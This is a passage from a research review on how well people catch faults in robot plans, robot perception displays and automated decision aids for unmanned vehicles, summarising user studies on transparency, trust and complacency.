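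Participants answered five questions of two types. In the two "logic" questions, the robot could carry out every step of rearranging a tower of blocks, and participants had to predict whether the tower would end up in the right order. In the three "consistency" questions, the robot couldn't carry out the plan. In one plan, a one-armed robot picked up all the blocks before putting any down. In another, the robot placed a cone on a dumpster that was too high for it. In the third, where the task was to put a mug in the fridge, the robot tried to open something while already holding an object, which is almost exactly the fault on the kitchen tablet.

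Predictions were better with the simulation for both types, but the improvement was significant only for consistency. The paper reports this gain as up to 18% on average.

The simulator can display an error message when a step's precondition is false. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this and expected a strong effect for that reason. A participant who reads that the robot's hand isn't free doesn't need to work anything out from the video, so the effect could come from the messages, the video or both. Separating them would require one group that sees the video without messages and another that sees the messages without the video.

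The message may have mattered most in the kitchen. Viewers can see objects move in this simulator, but a change in an object's state may appear only as text, so they might not have been able to see whether the fridge had opened.

A second problem is that every consistency plan failed. If watching the simulation made people more pessimistic, they would do better on all three consistency questions without being any better at telling good plans from bad ones. On the logic questions, where one plan succeeded and one failed, pessimism would help with one and hurt with the other. The researchers found much the same pattern. Because only one of the five plans succeeded, the experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms.

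Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people struggled with consistency because of the action name "pick up". Participants knew that the robot had one arm, but most people think of picking something up as leaving them with a hand free. That would also explain why the kitchen tablet's plan looks normal. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't test whether a more explicit name, such as "hold in the only gripper", would help.

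They noticed a similar mistake in the language models that wrote plans for their other experiments. When asked to put a bell pepper in a cooler, the models failed mostly because their plans violated preconditions, even though the prompt specified a one-armed robot. The researchers suspect that the models learned the human habit from their training data. If they are right, checkpoints would be less effective, because the reviewer would be least likely to notice a mistake that the planner is especially likely to make. A program with a table of preconditions isn't prone to this mistake.

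### Seeing and editing the plan

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets people develop a plan, whereas the experiments described so far gave them a finished one to judge. The user types a request, a language model turns it into a plan for two robot arms, and a simulation shows the result. The user can revise the plan and simulate it again before sending it to the real arms.

Thirty-five people each did one task three times, such as setting a table or clearing it into a box, with up to ten minutes for planning each time. The interface was different each time:

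- **No plan:** users could watch the simulation and retype their request, but couldn't see the plan.
- **Plan only:** they could also see the main steps.
- **Plan and editing:** they could open each step, play it separately and change its order or numbers.

With the full interface, participants felt more in control than with no plan (3.50 versus 3.15 on a five-point scale) and found the robot more transparent (4.77 versus 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Seeing the main steps without being able to edit them made no significant difference to either rating. This middle version is the closest to the kitchen tablet, so these results give little support to the idea that a list of steps will reassure people.

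Task success did not differ significantly between the three versions. Schroder and colleagues scored it from 0 to 3 by how many parts of the task the robot completed. The full interface was more work to use than the version with only the main steps (37.9 against 29.9 on a standard workload scale).

The experiment can't rule out that seeing the plan helps people catch mistakes. Every version included the simulation, so people who couldn't see the plan could still watch a cup land in the wrong place. The researchers didn't plant any faults. Different users got different plans from the language model, some presumably fine and others not, and nobody recorded which faults each user had the chance to notice. The software also corrected some faults before the user saw the plan, for example by adding movements to keep the two arms from colliding.

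Participants revised their plans 6.9 times on average with the full interface, compared with 3.7 times when they couldn't see the plan. They may have noticed more problems or found changes easier to make. Some comments suggest that people learned from the steps. One participant found them useful for seeing where the robot's version of the task differed from the request.

In a smaller experiment by some of the same researchers, many faults remained in robot programs even though people could watch them in simulation. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, had 18 people create the programs by chatting with a language model. Everyone could replay the simulated movement, and half also had automatic checks for problems such as collisions and excessive speed, with a button that asked the model to fix them. Programs made without the checks averaged 5.6, 5.4 and 3.9 out of 10 on the three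 tasks, compared with 6.8, 6.7 and 5.6 with the checks. The differences on the first two tasks were statistically significant.

However, the researchers used the same checks to produce the scores, so only one group could see what would be marked. Low scores without the checks also don't prove that people overlooked the faults. One participant didn't care about speed because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier. Another admitted to pressing the fix button without analysing the feedback, so people can leave the review to the software as well.

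### Detection, prediction, trust and felt transparency

The experiments measure different things, so their results are difficult to combine. The last column below gives the score a person would get by approving every plan or rule, where it can be calculated from the experiment's design.

| Experiment | What people did | Planted faults | Main measures | Score for approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
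| Siu and colleagues | Judged rules | Yes, in half | Accuracy, confidence | 50% |
| Hurley and colleagues | Judged rules | Yes | Accuracy, confidence | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues | Accepted or rejected plans | Yes, in half of the language model's plans | Accuracy, trust | 50%, or 100% for the classical planner |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Predicted whether plans would succeed | Yes, in four of five | Accuracy | 20% |
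| Schroder and colleagues | Developed a plan | No | Felt control and transparency, workload, task success | Not applicable |
| Kim and colleagues | Developed a program | No | Program quality | Not applicable |

In the first row, an accuracy of 60% would be better than approving everything. In the fourth, it would be much better than approving everything but worse than rejecting everything, which scores 80%. Experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles, covered in a later section, also use accept-or-reject decisions and are closer to working conditions.

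Predicting failure also requires less than finding the fault. An owner who suspects a plan will fail can press stop, but to correct the plan they need to know what is wrong with it, such as that the fridge has to be opened first. Siu and colleagues partly tested whether people could find the fault, by asking them why a rule was invalid. Hurley and colleagues' participants often gave the right answer with an example that didn't support it, which shows that people can judge correctly without identifying the reason.

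Trust is a poor substitute for either measure. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the classical planner more than the language model, and they were right to, since its plans were always correct. But trust based on a planner's overall record doesn't help people much in judging a particular plan, and they may be least likely to look for mistakes when the planner is nearly always right.

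Ratings of how transparent a robot seems have a similar limitation. Schroder and colleagues collected them with statements such as "It is clear to me what the robot does." Someone who reads PickUp(mug), Open(fridge) and imagines a person with two hands could agree completely, even if the robot has only one hand and can't open the fridge while holding the mug.

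## Experiments in which people check what a robot has perceived

Checking what a robot has perceived should be easier than judging its plan, because a person can compare the display with the scene instead of working out what would happen if the robot followed the plan. People seem able to check the display this way when they know something is wrong. There is much less evidence on whether they notice mistakes when they have no particular reason to look.

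### Adding the object that the robot missed

In *Happily Error After*, Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) tested an interface that shows a robot arm's surroundings as a virtual scene. Software outlines the objects in a camera image, much as it would to make a mask, and puts a 3D model of each one on a virtual table. Any object it misses has no model. The interface also projects the camera image onto the virtual table, so the user can look for real objects without models.

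To fix an omission, the user picks the object from a menu and places its model where the real object is. The software that plans the arm's path then treats it as an obstacle. If the kitchen robot worked like this, adding the jar would change the arm's route as well as the picture. In an earlier description of the system, *What You See Is (not) What You Get* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023), users can also move a camera on the arm to look from another angle, which helps when one object hides another.

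In the experiment, 56 participants each did four trials in a virtual-reality headset and four on an ordinary screen. A hammer, a screwdriver and a banana lay in front of a real robot arm, and the researchers made the robot miss one of them in every trial. Participants added the missing object, watched the virtual arm pick it up, and then sent the same movement to the real arm.

The first trial with each interface was for practice. These are the averages for that trial:

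| | Virtual reality | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the participant added the missing object | 81 s | 35 s |
| Time from then until they told the virtual arm to pick it up | 135 s | 114 s |
| Distance between the model and the real object | 5 cm | 4 cm |
| Number of times they added the object | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The only statistically significant differences were in the time to add the object and the number of additions. Over the next three trials, participants got faster in virtual reality but not on the screen. Placement accuracy still didn't differ between the two. The researchers warn that their measure of distance is rough, and they didn't measure how often the real arm then picked up the object.

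Even on the screen, people took about two and a half minutes to make their first correction, though they probably spent much of that time learning the controls. This kind of correction therefore suits only a robot that waits for approval.

The main limit of the experiment is that exactly one of the three objects was missing every time, and participants were told to add it. They never had to decide whether anything was wrong, only to find the toy that had no model, and they could keep looking until they did. The experiment therefore measures how well people correct an omission they know about, and it can't show how often they would notice one that nobody had mentioned.

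There was also no trial with a complete scene, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms in the usual way. Participants did, however, make changes that resembled false alarms. Many moved objects that the robot had already detected, to improve their positions, and many tried to rotate objects although the robot didn't need that. Wozniak and colleagues point out that the models didn't look exactly like the real toys, which made it hard to tell what counted as an error. An owner who sees a generic jar slightly to the left of the real one would have the same difficulty.

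### Watching where the robot looks

A robot can also look at an object to show that it has selected it. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) gave a two-armed robot a movable head with eyes drawn on a screen. In one condition, the eyes pointed at the object or place the robot was attending to. In the other, each pupil also contained a small live picture of that object or place, like a reflection.

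Thirty-three people asked the robot to do things like put the red bottle on the white plate, and said "stop" if they noticed a mistake. They were not told what the robot's eyes were for. Each person did three trials per condition. The robot did one correctly, picked up the wrong object in another, and put the right object on the wrong plate in the other.

Participants stopped the robot earlier when they could see the reflections. The average time from the start of the action to the stop fell from 5.5 to 4.7 seconds for a wrong object and from 15.8 to 14.6 seconds for a wrong plate. The overall effect was statistically significant, but a gain of about a second is modest, given that the robot looked at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there. A few people used this early warning and stopped the robot about ten seconds sooner.

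Most of the others appeared to notice the robot look towards the wrong plate, but waited for the arm's movement to confirm the mistake before acting. This was reasonable, because a robot might look at a plate just to scan the table. A label such as "I will put the bottle here" would remove that doubt, though Krüger and colleagues didn't test one.

The text of the paper doesn't state how many mistakes participants caught or how many correct actions they interrupted. Its statistical analysis appears to use 128 stop times from 132 faulty trials, so participants probably stopped nearly all of those trials. The other four could be missed mistakes or lost data.

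This high rate also comes from people who were watching the robot move, not from a check before it acted. Watching may be enough to catch a wrong mug, since the owner can say "stop" while the arm is carrying it, with little harm done. It protects the jar poorly, because the first clear sign of trouble might be the arm hitting it.

### Moving the object to suit the robot

In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) had 16 people wear an augmented-reality headset and hand a cube to a robot arm. With the display on, participants saw a wireframe cube where the robot estimated the real one was, and a translucent gripper where it planned to grasp. Once the participant gave a voice command, the plan stayed fixed and the arm moved.

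In half of the conditions, the researchers shifted the robot's estimate by about 10 cm and tilted it by about 10 degrees around each axis. They expected participants to compensate by moving the cube into the gripper. Each participant continued until they had completed three successful handovers in each condition, for a total of 48 per condition.

Without the added error, four handovers failed with the display and four failed without it. With the error, four failed with the display and ten failed without it. As a share of all attempts, that is 8% against 17%. It makes sense that there were fewer failures with the display, but by a rough calculation a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.13).

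The researchers' observations of how people moved are more informative. With the display, participants quickly moved the cube to where the robot planned to grasp and then held still, whereas without it they kept adjusting as the arm approached. The display evidently let them see a 10 cm error and correct for it.

But the participants moved the cube to where the robot mistakenly located it, and none of them corrected its estimate or rejected its plan. Moving the object works only if a person is holding it. The owner of the kitchen robot could in principle slide the blue mug to the robot's estimated position, but would be better off with a robot that accepts corrections.

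The display raised average trust from 3.1 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. The added error lowered it from 3.7 to 3.3, but this drop was not statistically significant, so trust ratings did not reliably show whether the robot's perception was right. One participant found a slight offset distracting even without the added error. Such small misalignments could cause false alarms when people check a robot's perception before it acts.

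### Overlays in automated cars

Researchers have tested many displays of what an automated car detects, usually coloured shapes or boxes drawn over the road. Most of these experiments measured how people felt about the car.

*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies in which every detected road user and sign was coloured. In the first, 32 people watched simulated drives with perfect colouring. In the second, 41 people watched video of a real drive through a German city, where a model chose the colours, which flickered and were sometimes wrong.

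The flawed colouring raised people's ratings of their own awareness of the situation from 16.6 to 21.0 on a standard questionnaire. Trust barely changed (3.31 without colouring and 3.32 with it). Participants also rated the car's ability to recognise things more highly when they could see the colouring, although it contained visible errors. One participant, however, wrote that it had revealed how bad the recognition still was. The researchers didn't ask anybody to point out errors, so they can't say how many people noticed them.

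Other studies have the same gap. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025), 114 people played a remote assistant helping a stopped car. They saw boxes, coloured pixels, both or neither, and the type of display made no significant difference to their understanding, awareness or trust. The displays contained no detection errors to catch. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) measured trust, mental load, awareness and perceived safety, and found signs that people trusted automated cars too much. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested how highlighting hazards affected 20 drivers' awareness of objects on the road.

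In *A Transparency Paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 passengers simulated rides in a car that announced what it perceived. They planted errors in the announcements, such as "van ahead on my lane" when the vehicle was an ordinary car. One of 22 statements was wrong on one ride, and 12 of 24 were wrong on another. Passengers could press a button whenever a statement or a driving decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

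They pressed it 1.6 times on average on the ride with one error and 4.9 times on the ride with 12, or about three more presses for every ten additional errors. A passenger could notice that a car was shown as a van and still feel safe, so this isn't a detection rate. The errors never affected the driving, so ignoring them was often sensible.

Passengers also took a ride on which the car used vague words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which concealed any errors. They were less anxious on this ride than on the one with 12 errors (2.8 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). The word "mug" on the kitchen tablet is also too vague to reveal the mix-up.

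### A missing box on the road

The experiment closest to showing people a faulty mask is *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). In a driving simulator, 48 drivers supervised a car that steered itself but could fail without warning. One group saw boxes around detected objects, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard had no box on displays that included boxes, and the path could run straight through the hazard on displays that included one. No alarm sounded, and the driver had to brake or steer.

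Drivers took over in 186 (about 85%) of the 218 events that the paper summarises, although six events for each of 48 drivers would make 288. The type of display had no significant main effect on this rate. Darkness and hidden hazards had a much clearer effect, and both lowered the rate. With 12 drivers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the displays.

Drivers could see the road, so they could brake for a pedestrian without looking at the boxes. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how often people noticed a missing box. The takeover rate wasn't significantly different in the group without a display. To find out whether people notice omissions in the display, researchers would have to ask them about it, or have them review it before the hazard becomes obvious.

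Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which was associated with more takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well conclude they were paying attention. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

Drivers who saw boxes alone reported more awareness than those who saw boxes and a planned path, so adding information may have made the display harder to use. Drivers who saw the planned path also trusted the car more than those who saw nothing, even though they rated it after failures.

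An older study, *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2021), was somewhat more favourable to displays. It found that showing information over the road had more potential to prevent crashes during unannounced malfunctions than the comparison display, although many drivers crashed with either display.

### Finding a fault with and without a warning

It is easier to identify which object is missing than to judge whether any are missing, so telling reviewers that one is missing improves their score even if their eyesight and judgement stay the same. Suppose the invented reviewer from section 1, who has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% when checking objects one at a time, is told that exactly one of three objects is missing. They then only have to choose the one they doubt most. Under the standard model of signal detection, they would be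 right about 77% of the time. They also couldn't raise a false alarm about a complete scene, because they would never be shown one.

A warning also makes people look, even if habituation would otherwise have made them careless. In Wozniak and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants couldn't finish a trial without looking for the missing object.

Drivers in simulator experiments usually get some warning of failures too. Wang and colleagues gave their drivers a practice failure before the real drive. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which every automated drive included a failure, a potential collision with a motorcycle. The instructions told drivers that the system might detect objects wrongly and that they would need to intervene. Krüger and colleagues' robot made mistakes in two thirds of its trials,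 so its users soon had good reason to be suspicious. For a robot that seldom makes mistakes, catch rates from experiments like these are more likely to be too high than too low.

None of these studies planted occasional faults in a robot's masks or lists of relevant objects and counted how many of them people caught, and there may be no such experiment yet. It wouldn't be especially difficult to run. If 100 people each reviewed 40 masks, including two faulty ones, there would be 200 chances to catch a fault and 3,800 chances to raise a false alarm. Half the faulty masks could mark the wrong object and half could leave an object out. Participants would also need another task to do at the same time, because the owner of a kitchen robot would usually be doing something else while it worked.

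## Experiments with operators who accept or reject plans for unmanned vehicles

Armed forces want one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles (drones, boats or ground vehicles with no crew on board) while software proposes what each should do. The supervisor sees a proposed plan and either accepts it or chooses something else, much like a person at a robot checkpoint. Psychologists have tested this decision on a much larger scale than robot researchers have. In one experiment, 131 students each reviewed 200 recommendations, 50 of them faulty, which gave them about 6,500 chances in total to catch a fault.

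### Plan A or Plan B

Researchers at the University of Western Australia ran most of these experiments using versions of one computer task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a typical version. The participant sees a map with a search area and two vehicles, and chooses the better vehicle for the mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and lower scores are better. Percentages on the screen show how much each score counts. Symbols on the map stand for conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's score if they lie on its path.

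A decision aid called the Recommender makes the same calculation. It labels its choice Plan A and the other vehicle Plan B. The participant has 25 seconds to pick one, or 60 in some other versions, and then learns whether the choice was right. The researchers decide how often the Recommender is wrong, and participants know that it makes mistakes.

In an invented mission, travel time has a weight of 80%. Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 35, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 14 minutes, so vehicle 2 is better. A Recommender that leaves out the storm wrongly proposes vehicle 1. If it adds only 10 minutes for the storm, it gets 40 minutes instead of 44 for vehicle 1 and still correctly proposes vehicle 2. The researchers included some harmless errors like this one so that participants couldn't just reject every plan with a mistake in its working.

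### Goal, reasons and predicted outcome

Most of these experiments vary how much the aid explains. Their designers usually start from a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014, known as situation awareness-based agent transparency. It has three levels:

- **Level 1:** what the aid is trying to do and what it proposes
- **Level 2:** why it proposes that
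- **Level 3:** what it predicts will happen if the operator agrees, and how uncertain the prediction is

A display at one level normally includes the levels below it. The kitchen tablet's plan is Level 1. "The blue mug, because it is the owner's" would be Level 2, and "the arm will pass 3 cm from the jar" would be Level 3. The simulated preview in PerceptTwin is also a kind of Level 3 display.

Each transparency level shows quite different information from one experiment to another. In the Western Australian task, the low-transparency display shows little more than how the Recommender ranks the three scores by importance. The high-transparency display adds a bar graph of the Recommender's calculation, with a symbol for each condition included and the amount that condition added or subtracted. If the Recommender leaves a storm out of the calculation, the graph has no storm symbol. The map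 shows the storm on both displays, so participants with the low-transparency display can still find the mistake by doing the calculation themselves.

### Converting hits into detection rates

In these papers a "hit" usually means accepting good advice, and a "correct rejection" means rejecting bad advice. The correct rejection rate is then the error detection rate, and the false alarm rate, meaning the share of good advice rejected, is one minus the hit rate. An operator with 90% hits and 70% correct rejections catches 70% of the faulty plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the same whether a "hit" means accepting good advice or rejecting bad advice.

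The conversion matters because a display can raise the hit rate and overall accuracy without helping anyone catch a fault. This distinction is easy to miss in an early experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise it as showing that people used advice more accurately when the aid explained more, without taking longer or finding the work harder. Some of the explanations included uncertainties, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The specific benefit Tatasciore and colleagues mention for this kind of display is a higher hit rate, meaning that people accepted more of the good advice.

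### Convoys and the return of complacency

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each. Participants guided a simulated convoy of one crewed and two unmanned vehicles through a town. At 18 points, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and 6 of these suggestions were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from a commander's text messages, which reported whether a danger marked on the map was real or had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions, so they had more to do than the students in Western Australia.

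A third of the participants saw only the suggestion, another third also saw the reason for it, and the rest saw both as well as the age of the information, for example six hours. Level 3 in the original model covers predicted outcomes, so it differs from the fullest display here, which adds only the age of a report.

In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the convoy's current route but nothing about the detour. In the second, it showed dangers on both routes, so the agent's reasons were longer. The rates below come from the average numbers of mistakes.

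| What the agent showed | Bad suggestions rejected, first experiment | Good suggestions rejected, first experiment | Bad suggestions rejected, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 46% | 7% | 83% |
| Suggestion and reason | 81% | 9% | 85% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 56% | 6% | 75% |

In the first experiment, adding a short reason raised detection by 35 percentage points and false alarms by only 2, so people became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The reason probably helped them see what to check. For example, if the agent recommends a detour because of fog, the operator can look for a message about fog.

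Also showing how old the information was undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues argue that the age was ambiguous, which encouraged complacency. A six-hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and an operator who can't tell may go along with the agent. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it with a fuller display that was easy to interpret. The drop was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because each group had 20 people and individuals differed widely.

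In the first experiment, people who saw the suggestion and reason caught the most faults but trusted the agent least, rating it 54 on average on a scale from 12 to 84. Those who also saw the age of the information gave it an average of 62. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust rating would therefore have passed over the one with which people caught the most faults.

In the second experiment, the differences between displays were not significant, and people caught most of the faults even when the agent gave no reason. Knowing what lay on both routes seems to have helped at least as much as the agent's reasons did. But part of the improvement may be due to greater suspicion. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiments, reports that people with more information about their surroundings rejected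 more of the agent's recommendations, regardless of what the agent explained.

### When the aid is usually right

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check an automated aid less when it is more reliable. Each of the 193 participants completed 120 missions with an aid called the Recommender, which gave correct advice on either 65% or 90% of them. Half of the participants saw the results of its calculations, and the other half also saw how it had reached them.

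Among people who saw the full calculations, those with the less reliable aid rejected 76% of its bad advice, and those with the more reliable aid rejected 65%. People who had the more reliable aid but saw the simpler display rejected 67%, so showing the full calculations did not help people reject that aid's bad advice.

The evidence for the 11-point drop is weaker than the paper's p value of 0.02 suggests. That value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The broader test of whether the effect of reliability differed between displays was not significant. The 65% figure is also based on at most 12 faulty plans per person, and probably fewer, because the researchers counted a mission as unreliable if the Recommender's working was wrong, even when its advice was right.

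A more reliable planner can let fewer faults through even if the operator catches a smaller share of them. For example, if 35 of 100 plans are faulty and the operator catches 76% of those, about 8 faulty plans get past. If 10 are faulty and the operator catches 65%, about 3 or 4 get past. The drop in detection offsets some, but far from all, of the benefit of a better planner.

Transparency helped when the advice was good. People who saw the full calculations averaged 94% hits, compared with 88% for those who saw the simpler display. To score a hit, participants also had to judge correctly whether the Recommender's working was accurate, so some may have accepted good advice without scoring one. The false alarm rates were therefore at most 6% and 12%.

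### Full working or a confidence label

In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 study, 131 students used a Recommender that was right on 75% of missions. Each student completed 100 missions with the simpler display and 100 with the full calculation. For 67 of the students, the Recommender also labelled each piece of advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students were correctly told in training that advice with these labels was right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively.

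| Condition | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler display | 72% | 14% |
| Full calculation | 73% | 9% |
| Label "somewhat confident" | 74% | 13% |
| Label "highly confident" | 64% | 9% |

The full calculation cut false alarms by about a third and made correct decisions a second faster, but it barely changed detection. This is surprising, because the graph made some faults much easier to find. Anyone who compares the graph with the map can spot a missing storm symbol at a glance. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people don't always process the extra information well enough to verify the advice. They may find it convincing without checking it, which would explain why they agreed with the Recommender more often.

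The simpler display helped people little overall. Their accuracy with it, calculated from the rates in the table, was about 83%, roughly the same as on 20 practice missions without any aid. With the full calculation, it was about 87%. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75% accuracy.

The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy compared with giving no label. Participants rejected more advice, both good and bad, when it was labelled "somewhat confident" and less when it was labelled "highly confident", but their ability to tell good advice from bad stayed about the same. This is a sensible response to accurate labels, since 20 of every 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations were wrong, compared with only 5 of every 50 "highly confident" ones.

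People caught only 64% of the confident mistakes, even with well-calibrated labels. Showing the full calculation did not significantly change how people responded to the labels. A robot vision system that confidently mistook the white mug for the blue one would likewise make its owner less likely to notice the error.

### Explanations without a recommendation

Perhaps people check less because the aid has already given them an answer. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by separating the explanation from the recommendation. Each of the 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. They saw no explanation, the calculated scores, or the full calculation, depending on their group. The recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions.

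Participants chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one. The explanations improved their choices only when shown with a recommendation. Participants were better at judging whether the displayed calculations were accurate when they had no recommendation (94% against 93%). This difference was statistically significant and suggests they checked more closely, but it was tiny and didn't lead to better decisions.

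Participants could have reached 89% accuracy while catching anywhere from 37% to 100% of the bad advice. They would have caught 37% if they accepted all the good advice, and 100% if they wrongly rejected 13% of the good advice. If their false alarm rate was 6% to 9%, in line with the earlier experiments, they would have caught between 65% and 80% of the bad advice.

Designers of robot checkpoints can't easily leave out the recommendation, because the plan is what the robot is about to do. The finding is somewhat reassuring for them, since it gives little reason to think that people would decide better if the robot showed its perception and reasoning but let them choose the plan.

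### Letting people ask for the explanation

People who choose to open an explanation might read it more carefully than people who always have it on the screen. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which reports two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions. In one part of each experiment, participants could choose between the simpler display and the full calculation on every mission.

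Operators chose the full calculation on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although doing so carried no penalty. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 operators never opened it. Those who varied their choice in the first experiment tended to ask for more on missions they rated as harder. This is reasonable if the hard missions are also the ones where the aid errs, but a robot can make a mistake on a task that seems very easy, such as putting a mug in the fridge.

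Choosing the display didn't improve accuracy in either experiment. Nor did the full calculation significantly improve the detection of bad advice. For the first experiment, it is possible to estimate the detection rates from the hit rates and from a measure of bias:

c = −½ [z(good advice accepted) + z(bad advice accepted)]

A more negative c means that people lean more towards agreeing. With the simpler display, people accepted 88% of the good advice and c was −0.30, which implies that they accepted about 28% of the bad advice and rejected 72%. By the same method, people rejected about 69% of the bad advice when they chose the display and 67% when they always had the full calculation. These estimates are approximate because the method uses group averages, but when applied to the 2024 study it comes within two percentage points of the reported rates. The differences between the three conditions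 could easily be due to chance, and they don't suggest that explaining more helps people catch faults.

The first experiment also varied the stakes by deducting more of the participant's bonus for mistakes on some missions. This had no effect on how often people rejected bad advice or asked for the full calculation. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), which used the same bonus scheme in a similar task and found that higher stakes led people to verify more advice and reject more of the bad advice. We therefore can't safely assume that a robot's owner will review a dangerous plan more carefully than a harmless one.

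Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments because their new results differed somewhat from their earlier ones. On average, the full calculation raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered perceived workload and increased trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the aid, and it did not make them better at rejecting bad advice. This result bears more directly on checkpoints than any other in the field. It comes from one laboratory and one task, but it summarises tens of thousands of decisions.

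### A favourable review and an inconclusive meta-analysis

Researchers who have reviewed the wider literature disagree about whether transparency works. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed studies from safety-critical work in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this review among several that associate more transparency with more accurate use of automation, without added time or workload. Bhaskara was more cautious in a review for Australia's defence science agency, noting that the highest level of transparency didn't always produce the best outcome.

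In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. A talk abstract published by TorCHI, a Toronto association for human–computer interaction, draws a stronger conclusion from Rajabiyazdi's work. According to the abstract, there is little evidence that transparency generalises as a principle, and different implementations have produced contradictory results even in similar settings.

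Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. A narrative review, which describes studies one by one and looks for a pattern, can report that most of them found a benefit. Rajabiyazdi (2023) counts 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues and 5 in an earlier one by Bhaskara and colleagues, and classes both as narrative. A meta-analysis estimates the average effect and how precisely the studies determine it. If the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of τ, and each of k studies measures its own effect with a standard error of σ, the standard error of the average is

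SE = √((τ² + σ²) / k)

As an invented example, suppose ten studies show an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, with τ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3. The standard error is 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.61. A narrative reviewer would be right to report mostly positive results, even though the average benefit isn't statistically established. An inconclusive meta-analysis is not evidence that transparency has no effect.

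The methods can't explain everything, because Tatasciore and colleagues also list a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) on the favourable side. The choice of studies probably matters a great deal. The Western Australian experiments use similar displays and mostly agree with one another. A collection that mixes bar graphs, written reasons and the age of intelligence reports will give more varied results, as the convoy experiments did with just three displays. Unpublished failures could also make a literature look more favourable than it should, so Tatasciore and colleagues argue that such analyses should include null results like theirs.

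Better performance also doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more faults. In the Western Australian experiments, transparency improved performance mainly because people stopped rejecting good advice. The favourable reviews and the doubtful meta-analysis could both be correct about average performance without settling whether people catch more faults, which is the more important question for a robot that could hurt someone.

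### From vehicle missions to kitchens and factories

In the Western Australian experiments where the rates are known or can be estimated, people rejected roughly two thirds to three quarters of the bad advice. The estimate for Chen and colleagues' robot plans was similar. People at home would probably do worse on faults that need equally careful checking.

In the Western Australian task, Plan B was always right when Plan A was wrong, and the students could choose it with one click. The owner of the kitchen robot has no second plan to choose, so rejecting the plan leaves the mug on the counter, and correcting it takes more than one click. Approving is the quickest way to get the job done, which gives the owner a reason to approve that the students didn't have.

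The advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a useful household robot's plans would be, with about one in ten to one in three recommendations faulty. The drop in detection from 76% to 65% in the 2023 comparison suggests that people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer. None of these studies tested an aid that was wrong once in a hundred or once in a thousand times. Estimating detection at those rates would be guesswork, though there is little reason to expect the trend to reverse.

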